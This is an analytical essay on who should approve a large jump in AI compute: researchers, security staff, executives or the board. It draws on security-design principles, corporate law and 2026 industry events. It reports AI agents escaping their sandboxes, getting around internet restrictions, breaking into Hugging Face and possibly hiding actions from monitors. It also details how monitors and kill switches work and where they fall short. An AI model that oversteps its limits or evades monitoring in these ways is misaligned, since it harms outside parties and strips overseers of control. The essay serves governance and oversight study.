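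A fixed spending threshold would soon have the same problem. The median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, was just over $600 in mid-August. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* gives a figure of $1,500 for September, and the figure reported for October was $2,400. A rule that sent anything above $2,000 a day to an executive would not have applied to the median researcher in September, but a month later it would have applied to at least half of all researchers.

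The work also needs attention from someone who understands it. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar reports that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The researcher who set the task is much more likely to notice a problem than an executive reading a summary.

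But these figures are weak evidence about who should approve the largest requests. At $3 per GPU-hour, the 20,000-GPU run would cost $1.44 million a day, as much as 600 median researchers' agent use cost in October. A company could review that run even if it had no way to review every agent's work.

Delay may also do less harm than the team claims. In August, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure research environments. The following week, GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop, as researchers found other uses for the chips. These uses were presumably not their first choices, so the restrictions still did some harm, but a delayed request doesn't have to leave thousands of GPUs idle.

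### When the team judges its own request

A team that approves its own compute has a conflict of interest. Its members want the results, but other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning after the July attack presumably delayed uninvolved teams, and Hugging Face had no say in the original run.

The same conflict affects ordinary costs. If the extra 18,000 GPUs come from colleagues or customers, the losses don't appear in the team's results. DORA describes a similar problem with cloud computing, where costs can go unchecked unless the company charges them to the teams that use it.

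Aghion and Tirole's theory also counts against the team. They argue that superiors should keep decisions on which they can't trust a subordinate's preferences, particularly when those decisions affect other divisions or the whole firm. They observe that companies have traditionally centralised long-term investment but often let divisions handle purchasing and short-term investment. An experiment in a sealed environment, using GPUs the team already has, is fairly similar to a purchasing decision, but a tenfold increase in compute isn't, because it takes GPUs from everyone else.

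The team's best reply is to accept some limits on its authority. DORA accepts the need for separation of duties and would meet it by having another team member review and approve each change. It would also automatically block any change that raised computing or storage costs above a threshold, even if a colleague had approved it. For AI compute, someone outside the team would set a standing limit, and a researcher could start any run within it once a colleague had checked the plan. The system would block anything larger.

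A colleague is well placed to notice when a much smaller experiment would answer the same question. But colleagues share a deadline, and each may need the other's approval next week. Banks have had serious trouble with traders who controlled the checks on their own trades. Peer review therefore protects better against honest mistakes than against a risk the whole team wants to take.

The standing limit at least makes the team choose between uses of its compute. OpenAI asked researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. Researchers who value the agents that much probably shouldn't set the limit on them, but they can clearly weigh the agents against other uses of GPUs.

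Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which a subordinate starts work without approval and the superior can stop it later. Stopping it has a cost, so the superior does so only when the potential loss is large. This could work well for an unproductive experiment, since the company can take back the remaining GPU time. It would not help if agents did serious damage on the second day and nobody checked until the ninth.

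Even DORA, which favors moving most approvals closer to the work, leaves a role for senior people in decisions that trade speed against business risk. The 20,000-GPU request involves that trade-off. Under its own best proposal, the research team could approve another 2,000-GPU run after peer review, but someone else would have to approve the tenfold increase.

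## The case for giving security the approval

If someone outside the research team has to approve a jump from 2,000 GPUs to 20,000, the security team is an obvious candidate. Security staff protect the company's networks, models and data from intruders, dishonest insiders and, increasingly, the company's own AI agents. They gain nothing from the experiment, so they have little reason to play down its risks. They also see the networks, login credentials and shared services that many projects depend on, whereas a research team mostly sees what its own project uses.

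Security staff can also enforce a refusal, because a security engineer can configure the cluster to block the team's jobs from running on the extra GPUs. An executive who turns down a request relies on people to comply.

### The theory behind two keys

Most of the theory is decades old and concerns files, payments and weapons. None of it mentions compute allotments, so any claim that it applies to them is an inference.

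*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, including separation of privilege, which holds that a lock should need two keys where feasible. Different people can then hold the keys, so a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes often work this way. In the 20,000-GPU case, the research team would hold one key and security the other, so a run would need both a request from the team and approval from security.

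Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, people have no access until somebody grants it. The team would stay at 2,000 GPUs if the approver was on holiday or the approval software crashed. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a faulty system for granting permission tends to refuse people wrongly, which someone soon notices, while a faulty system for excluding people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed.

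Complete mediation means checking every access, including during recovery and maintenance. For compute, the system would check every job, so the team could not get around a refusal by running its agents on another project's allotment. Least privilege means giving each user and program only the access required for its work. An approver could grant 20,000 GPUs for three weeks and still deny the agents internet access.

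In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney added an idea from bookkeeping. They argued that military computer security mainly aimed to keep secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. The agency now called NIST co-sponsored a workshop in response that October, according to its *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

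Clark and Wilson illustrated separation of duty with a purchase. One person authorises the order, and others record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. An employee who could do every step alone could pay a fictitious supplier for goods that never arrived. If a different person does each step, the records should match reality unless those people conspire.

A compute request can work the same way. The research lead submits it, security approves it, an operations engineer releases the quota, and someone else compares the GPU-hours used with the 10,080,000 approved. Clark and Wilson also wanted staff to change important records only through certified programs, and they barred whoever certifies a program from using it. Under that rule, the engineer who certifies the quota software could not use it to allocate GPUs. The rule is harder to follow when AI agents write infrastructure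 code, because an agent might help build the software that limits its own compute.

NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, puts these ideas in a form that an auditor can check. Under its separation-of-duties control, an organisation lists in writing the duties it wants to keep apart and sets people's system access to match. The organisation also chooses which actions need dual authorization, meaning approval by two people. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and advises considering the risks of requiring two approvals when safety demands an immediate response. An AI company that followed this advice might require two people to release 18,000 more GPUs but let one person shut them down.

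Two-person control is strictest for nuclear weapons. Saltzer and Schroeder cite a defence system that fires one only if two different people give the correct command. The US military's two-person rule also covers access to the weapons, and requires each person to be able to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. That last requirement is hard to meet for compute, because a security engineer who can't follow the experiment can sign the approval but can't check much of the plan. A researcher who can't read a network configuration has the same problem.

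Security could hold a key to the GPUs without deciding whether the run is a good idea. This narrow role would resemble that of the two officers in a US missile launch centre, who confirm that an order is genuine and carry it out together. The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

Here is how these rules would divide the 20,000-GPU request if security held the approval:

| Step | Who does it | What that person may not do |
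|---|---|---|
| Submit the plan | The research team's lead | Approve the plan or change the quota |
| Approve the plan | A security officer who understands the agents' access | Submit the request or release the GPUs |
| Release the quota | An operations engineer | Release more than the approved amount or certify the quota software |
| Read the logs | Monitoring staff outside the group that approved the run | Grant access or edit the logs |

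The need for separate log readers complicates the case for security. NIST's rule on access controls and audit would bar the staff who approve compute from running its logs, so a company would have to split its security department in two or give the logs to another department. Saltzer and Schroeder add a practical reason to be careful with these logs, since a clever attacker can erase the traces of a break-in.

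### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

The best public example of security conditions determining which work can run is OpenAI's response to the July attack on Hugging Face and to a September incident in which another model got around limits on its internet access during training.

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some restarted under new controls, but a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI prioritized restarting safety and alignment work.

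Workloads that run model-written code now need stronger isolation. Higher-risk workloads also need network barriers so that one breach alone does not open a path to the internet. Monitoring must cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and everything Astra does with tools. The strictest safeguards apply to Astra and to cyber-related work.

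These conditions depend on what a model can do and what it can reach, not on the amount of compute, so a team that met them with 2,000 GPUs would presumably meet them with 20,000 if monitoring kept up. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning and on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but it has not named those people.

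If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real violation within 30 minutes. This is a fail-safe default for work already under way, because uncertainty leads to a pause. Security shares this duty with the other two teams, so the rule gives it no special authority over the run.

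September's incident tested these arrangements. According to Business Today, monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, the responders missed the deadline by about two hours.

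OpenAI then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own defences again to test them. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. Training of other models restarted on October 1, 11 days after the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

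In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a faster way to stop work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an order to stop that job. A job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output.

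This is close to complete mediation. Even the 35-second delay has a precedent in Saltzer and Schroeder, who advised scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier permission check to save time. Control Room reuses results to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. With 20,000 GPUs running, 35 seconds uses about 190 GPU-hours, whereas September's two and a half hours would have used 50,000. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only once a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered the stop. Control Room would not have resolved September's confusion about whether to order one.

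Control Room strengthens the argument that security could enforce a refusal. As published, however, it checks whether a job has permission to run, not how much compute the job uses. OpenAI could presumably attach a GPU-hour limit to each job ID, which would let the system block unapproved compute escalations.

### What security staff can judge

Security staff can find out whether the agents could reach the internet or start unmonitored jobs. They are much less likely to know whether the experiment needs 20,000 GPUs or would work with 4,000, so they could approve a run that is perfectly contained but wastes $30 million.

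Security teams may also be unable to tell whether a model is too capable. In September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Although that decision concerned a release, someone approving a larger training run would face the same question about behaviour, which a stronger sandbox would not resolve.

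OpenAI's security rules depend on judgments about capability. The company required monitoring of all of Astra's tool use only after determining on August 7 that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. A security team with sole authority to approve compute escalations would still need other people to test the model first.

The record is mixed even on containment. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not grasp how serious the wider problem was. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about, the evaluations resumed, and agents broke into Hugging Face within about a week. OpenAI does not specify who allowed the evaluations to resume, but a security team asked to approve them at that point might well have done so.

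Access to the whole infrastructure helps only if somebody monitors it. Fortune (2026) reports that before July, OpenAI closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads", which did not include the evaluations behind the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely monitoring agents' logs was elementary. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, it alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had broken into Hugging Face. This evidence supports monitoring the logs more strongly than it supports letting security approve the run.

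At this scale, software has to do most of the reading. OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before deciding whether to involve a person. A monitoring model can also order Control Room to stop a job. If the monitor were a copy of the model it watched, separation of privilege would be weak, because the same flaw could mislead both.

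This monitoring gives security some stake in compute after all. Monitoring the 20,000-GPU run could take another 2 million GPU-hours, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. If security approves runs only when they include enough monitoring, it is also deciding how much compute its own work gets. The condition may still be right, but someone outside security should check the amount.

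### Why security might refuse too much

If agents escape, people will ask who approved the run, but nobody may ever find out that an experiment security refused would have worked. A security officer therefore has a reason to be more cautious than the company as a whole would want.

Suppose a run would earn the company $60 million after costs, and an escape would cost it $1 billion. On average, the company gains from approving the run if the chance of an escape is below 6 percent. A security officer who takes full blame for an escape but gets only a tenth of the credit for the research would refuse if the chance were above 0.6 percent. A research lead who gets full credit but takes only a tenth of the blame would go ahead if it were below 60 percent.

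If research and security must both agree, the more cautious of the two sets the standard, so their biases don't average out. The run would go ahead only if the chance of an escape was below 0.6 percent. These figures are invented, and they leave out harm to outsiders that the company would not pay for, which would justify more caution. Still, requiring security's approval as well as research's could stop a good deal of worthwhile work.

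There is little public evidence that this has happened at OpenAI. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new requirements, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. But some of that delay may have been justified. After the September incident, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades made since July had proved insufficient, so the conditions were too lax in at least one respect. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops follow false alarms. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the company now stops too much work.

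Rules that are too strict could also weaken security if researchers look for ways around them. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be easy enough to use that people would routinely apply it correctly. According to The Insider, OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room, so it evidently takes the risk of bypasses seriously.

A security team may instead approve too much if it reports, as it usually does, to the executives whose projects it reviews.

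### A veto on stated conditions

Security's best reply is to ask for less power. It would hold a veto on stated conditions and leave the general decision about the run to someone else. Security staff would check the plan against a list agreed in advance, and they could refuse only by naming a condition that the plan failed to meet. For the 20,000-GPU request, the list might be:

- A single breach cannot give the agents internet access, and testers have attacked the environment since its last major change.
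- Monitoring covers all 20,000 GPUs, and the plan includes the compute to pay for it.
- Every job has an ID that links it to the original request, including jobs started by agents, so that one order can stop them all.
- No agent can raise its own quota or alter its own logs.
- Someone with authority to stop the run is on call at every hour.

OpenAI already does some version of the first three for at least part of its research. For testing, for example, it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through security boundaries from inside the research environment.

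The list would limit both kinds of bias. A security officer would no longer have to guess whether the chance of an escape was 0.5 percent or 5 percent. A research lead who disagreed with a refusal could fix the problem or show that the plan already met the condition. Executives might find it harder to dismiss a finding that half the GPUs have no monitoring than a general sense of unease.

However, the list can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did gain access, and monitoring detected it. A security officer with a list like this one might still have approved the run, because everyone believed the barrier worked.

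Security would therefore also need the power to stop a run for a reason not on the list, and to add a temporary condition when it discovers a new gap. Someone above both security and the research team could be required to confirm or drop the condition within a week, so that it doesn't become an indefinite refusal. That person would also be better placed to decide whether the run is worth $30 million and the compute it takes from everyone else.

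## The case for executive approval

An executive is usually best placed to weigh a $30 million run against other uses of the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI already leave final decisions about models to their chief executives, although Anthropic's CEO shares them with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Neither company's public rules extend this authority to compute, but according to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's senior leaders divide its compute between research and products.

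### Who can see what a request displaces

The main argument for executive approval is that compute is scarce. The 18,000 extra GPUs in the research team's request would have to come from customers, another research team or safety work. The research lead knows what the agents would do with the GPUs, and the head of sales knows which customers are waiting. Only executives can consult both and make the side that loses accept the decision.

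In 2026, after Claude took unauthorized actions, Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pretraining researchers took on security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work. Anthropic was reassigning people rather than GPUs, but no research lead or security officer could have ordered the change.

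Executives can also decide within hours. Keeping 18,000 GPUs idle for a week while a committee scheduled a meeting would cost about $9 million at $3 per GPU-hour. A company would probably use the GPUs for other work in the meantime, though, as OpenAI did in August.

Finally, when an executive approves an escalation, outsiders know whom to hold responsible. When a committee decides, the blame can be spread so widely that nobody bears it. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally announced the company's pause of some training in August and said it had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. But this advantage depends on the company saying who decided, and OpenAI has not said who approved the evaluations it resumed in July.

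### Gan's model of the trade-off

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled a lab that wants more safety research and can take the compute for it from customers or from capability research. Gan asks which option leaves customers better off for the same reduction in risk.

The model covers a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. This takes 18 months at full speed, with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. The lab's total compute doubles every six months. Gan sets the probability of a permanent loss of human control over AI at 75 percent, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25 percent. Because these are all assumptions, the results are useful for comparing policies but not for predicting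 catastrophe.

Safety research builds knowledge that reduces every later risk. Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. If that share is s percent, the speed of learning relative to full speed is:

½ + ½√(s/5)

Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

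Customers also have diminishing returns. If their share falls from 45 percent to i percent throughout the takeoff period, they lose this fraction of the value they would have received:

1 − √(i/45)

In the baseline, a regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5 percent of that value and lets each milestone slip by up to 12 months. If all the compute for extra safety work comes from customers' share, that share can fall to 35.2 percent and safety's can rise to 14.8 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57.7 percent, or to about 51 percent if the lab does most of the safety work early. What the lab learns early protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less by giving up compute while models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips.

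If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. Safety knowledge has more time to build up before each dangerous capability arrives, although people also spend longer exposed to the risks at each level of capability. In the baseline, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the longer exposure, and a point of compute taken from research reduces risk by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

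However, slower research also prolongs the takeoff period, after which the lab no longer needs compute for capability research. Customers lose a lot of service from this delay if the freed chips could serve them immediately, and much less if the chips are unsuitable for that. The table shows how much cumulative risk each source of compute removes per unit of service lost, in the model's own units.

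| When capability research ends | Compute taken from customers | Compute taken from capability research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed compute, and their share rises to 95 percent | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| Customers can use none of it, and their share stays at 45 percent | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Customers are the cheaper source if they would end up with more than 63.5 percent of the compute. Below that break-even point, capability research is cheaper.

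Several things can reverse the answer. Once customers have to give up more than about 30 percent of their service value, cutting capability research does less harm, even if they could use every freed chip. The same is true at the baseline budget if research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute. How the model values service matters even more. When Gan replaces the square root with a fourth root, so that customers' returns diminish faster, research should always contribute. With a three-quarter power, customers should bear the whole cut, even if they could use none of the freed chips.

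Anthropic's research share may already be above 64 percent. Gan calculates from the company's stock market filing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62 percent in 2025. Going by the 2026 figure, extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that figure includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

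This supports giving the decision to someone with a view of the whole company. No single department knows everything an approver would need to apply Gan's rule: how much more service customers want, which chips could provide it, how much research would slow down and how productive the safety work is.

Executives may not know exactly who uses their company's compute either. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so its top managers may have only a rough account. Authority to see everything also doesn't guarantee good judgment, as JPMorgan's leaders found in 2012 after approving a higher risk limit in the months before a trading disaster.

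Gan's model also leaves out the executives' own interests, because its decision-maker is a regulator trying to minimise catastrophe and the lab has no aims of its own. Gan suspects that Anthropic sells less service than customers would buy because it values research compute more highly, partly to stay ahead of rivals. Gan thinks a regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would take extra safety compute from that research. So even if executives have the widest view, their decisions may be bad for everyone else.

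### How executives used the power in 2026

OpenAI is the nearest public example of a company refusing a large compute escalation. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run because it first wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller experiments, meaning evidence that the models behave as intended. Its executives did not have full discretion, though. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards.

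OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after announcing the hold, but kept some smaller experimental runs paused. The September breach of its internet restrictions came about three weeks later, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

The model in that incident may have had nothing to do with the restarted run. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments, and the agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. Even so, when it restarted its largest run in August, parts of its research infrastructure had serious weaknesses.

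Outsiders have had little chance to check whether such restarts are justified. In an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

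Anthropic's restraint in November looks more deliberate. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that pre-training of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted better protection for its model weights and more work on alignment, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading US companies.

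When a newly trained model advances Anthropic's capabilities, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it to help develop more powerful successors, so that researchers have time to study it first. In the same essay, Amodei proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Unlike the training delay, the 14-day rule limits what a team may do with compute it already has. If the agents in the 20,000-GPU case ran on such a model, their three-week run would have to start two weeks late.

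Safety, security and alignment work is exempt from the wait. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic decides what counts as such work. Dean and Larsen's stricter test would leave less room for argument, because it treats any work that advances capabilities, even slightly, as capability research.

Tech Trenches also doubts that anyone outside could confirm the training delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and will see training begin. The post still accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic's October filing to sell shares had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It is harder to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The company's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but a stock index was adding them that day, which forced some funds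 to buy.

Executives may also have needed a push from their staff. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the two companies' summer pauses as a direct result of the letter. Amodei signed it too, so the executives were hardly unwilling.

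These episodes show that executives will sometimes accept a delay. They provide much less evidence about whether executives would refuse a run they believed would decide the race with a competitor. In the November essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

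### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's GPU requests and that its compute never came close to 20 percent. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then broke up the team.

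This is the clearest case against relying on executives alone. The leaders who made the promise also decided each request under it, and the team had no one else to appeal to. Each refusal may have seemed reasonable, since some product or training run probably needed the same chips urgently, but a long series of such refusals can still break a promise.

The wording would have weakened the promise even if OpenAI had kept it. Twenty percent of the compute secured by mid-2023 is a fixed amount, not a share of future compute. If a company's compute doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5 percent of the total after three years.

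OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of its compute that now goes to safety research. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference it covers, but that is not a share of all compute, so it does not show that OpenAI kept its earlier pledge. Gan cites a closer figure from Anthropic, which estimated from best-effort labels that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. One week is too short to reveal a trend, and OpenAI's pledge was a share of a different total.

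A company could make a promise of compute for safety work easier to keep by reserving the GPUs in advance. Executives would then have to take the compute away openly, instead of refusing requests one at a time.

### Growth and reversible restraint

Executives' pay usually depends partly on the value of the company, and investors judge them by growth. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that shareholders were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue appeared just as the company announced its August pause. Quarterly revenue had risen from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, but operating losses had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic was growing faster.

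Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that some safety work may be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". OpenAI did pause despite its investors' impatience, and even an executive who cares only about growth has reason to avoid a scandal. But the company would not bear all the harm from a serious accident, and a rival's new model is a more immediate threat to an executive than a disaster that may never happen.

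Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances occasionally leave it no choice. Outsiders rarely see the requests that executives wrongly approved, so Amodei's examples can't settle how often the company puts its mission first.

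A company's leaders can also weaken limits they set themselves. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully keeping that promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

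A larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be sure of safety. According to Semafor, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The executives proposed the change, and the board presumably agreed, since it has to approve changes to the policy.

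The current policy contains a narrower promise. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. An executive who wanted to approve a large run could therefore avoid the commitment by concluding that a rival was catching up, and executives under competitive pressure are likely to find that conclusion easy to reach.

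### When the executive is the insider

Besides weighing the risks badly, executives might misuse compute deliberately. Anthropic addresses this kind of danger when it recommends that future controls should restrain even the CEO. That recommendation concerns internal usage rules, but extending it to compute is a fairly direct inference.

A CEO who wanted to build a model with hidden loyalties, or have agents work secretly against a rival, would need a large block of GPUs. In the past, such a project would also have needed many researchers, any of whom could have refused or told someone. With agents doing the research, the CEO might need only the compute and a few trusted engineers. Control over compute would then be one of the last practical checks on the CEO, and it wouldn't work if the CEO alone could approve the request.

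Logs help only if someone can act on them. If the head of security reports to the CEO, an alert about the CEO's own project ends up with the CEO. Anthropic's process for reporting violations has a similar weakness. A complaint about the RSO must reach a director, but the policy sets no such rule for complaints about the CEO. The board's quarterly updates could easily arrive after a three-week run had ended.

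### What a second signature is worth

A natural reply is that the CEO should not decide alone. At Anthropic, the RSO must also approve the main decisions about risk. If the company extended this arrangement to large compute requests, a CEO could not quietly release 20,000 GPUs to a private project, because the RSO would read the plan and there would be a record of the request. The RSO might also notice an honest mistake.

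The value of the Responsible Scaling Officer's (RSO's) veto against a determined CEO depends on who can remove the officer, which Anthropic's policy does not specify. Suppose the CEO can, but dismissing the RSO would cost the company $200 million through resignations, bad publicity and lost customers. The RSO could then safely refuse a run that the CEO valued at $30 million. A refusal would be much less secure if the CEO valued the run at $2 billion, so the veto would be least reliable for the runs that mattered most.

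An officer who expects to lose may also approve reluctantly instead of refusing, so every request could have two signatures without getting a real second opinion. The CEO could get the same result without threatening anyone by choosing an RSO who already shared the CEO's view of the race.

The RSO's standing in the company also matters. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is much harder to push aside than an ordinary employee and can do the company serious harm by resigning. But a co-founder also tends to share the CEO's stake in the company's success, and a chief science officer has their own reasons to want research to proceed.

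A deadlock between the CEO and the RSO might not be reported to anyone else either. Anthropic's rule is to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a Risk Report after the CEO and the RSO have approved it. If the RSO refused and the CEO then appointed a successor more willing to approve, the directors might learn only of the successor's approval. Requiring the board's consent to appoint or dismiss the RSO, and immediate notice to directors of any refusal, would make this much harder. The CEO and the RSO could still decide most requests within hours.

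## The case for board approval

The case for board approval is that directors should themselves make any decision that could change how much danger the company poses to the public, because anyone below them who refuses the CEO risks losing their job. The board is the only body inside a company that can dismiss the CEO. Board approval goes further than using that power only to protect the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

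The 20,000-GPU request may be a decision of this kind. If the agents escaped, outsiders would bear much of the harm, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. The research lead wants the run to go ahead, and the security team usually reports to executives who want it too. An outside director has no project that needs the chips and usually has another career, so the CEO can't do much to punish them for refusing.

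Directors can also dismiss a CEO who is good at the job. In a case published by Delaware Courts, three directors suspended and later dismissed a CEO who had long resisted the board's oversight. The judge accepted that the CEO ran the business well, but held that directors may consider other factors and found that these three had acted in good faith.

However, directors normally owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to people its products might hurt. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people the company materially affects. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders can sue them if they don't.

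### What Delaware law asks of directors

Anthropic, like most large American companies, is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's courts have spent thirty years working out what directors must do about serious risks. None of the main cases involves AI, so any lesson about compute is an inference. The cases also concern when directors become personally liable, and directors can avoid liability while falling far short of good practice.

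The 1996 *Caremark* case established directors' basic duty to try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Caremark International, a health care company, had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors for not preventing them. The company had rules against such payments and audited whether staff followed them, so the shareholders had a weak case, and the judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement. He wrote that directors are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to meet this oversight duty.

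The ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries showed what such a failure might look like. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) describes a listeria outbreak from the company's ice cream that killed three people and led to a total recall. According to the shareholders' complaint, reports of positive tests for the bacteria never reached the directors. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) adds that the board had no food safety committee, although food safety was the company's most important legal risk.

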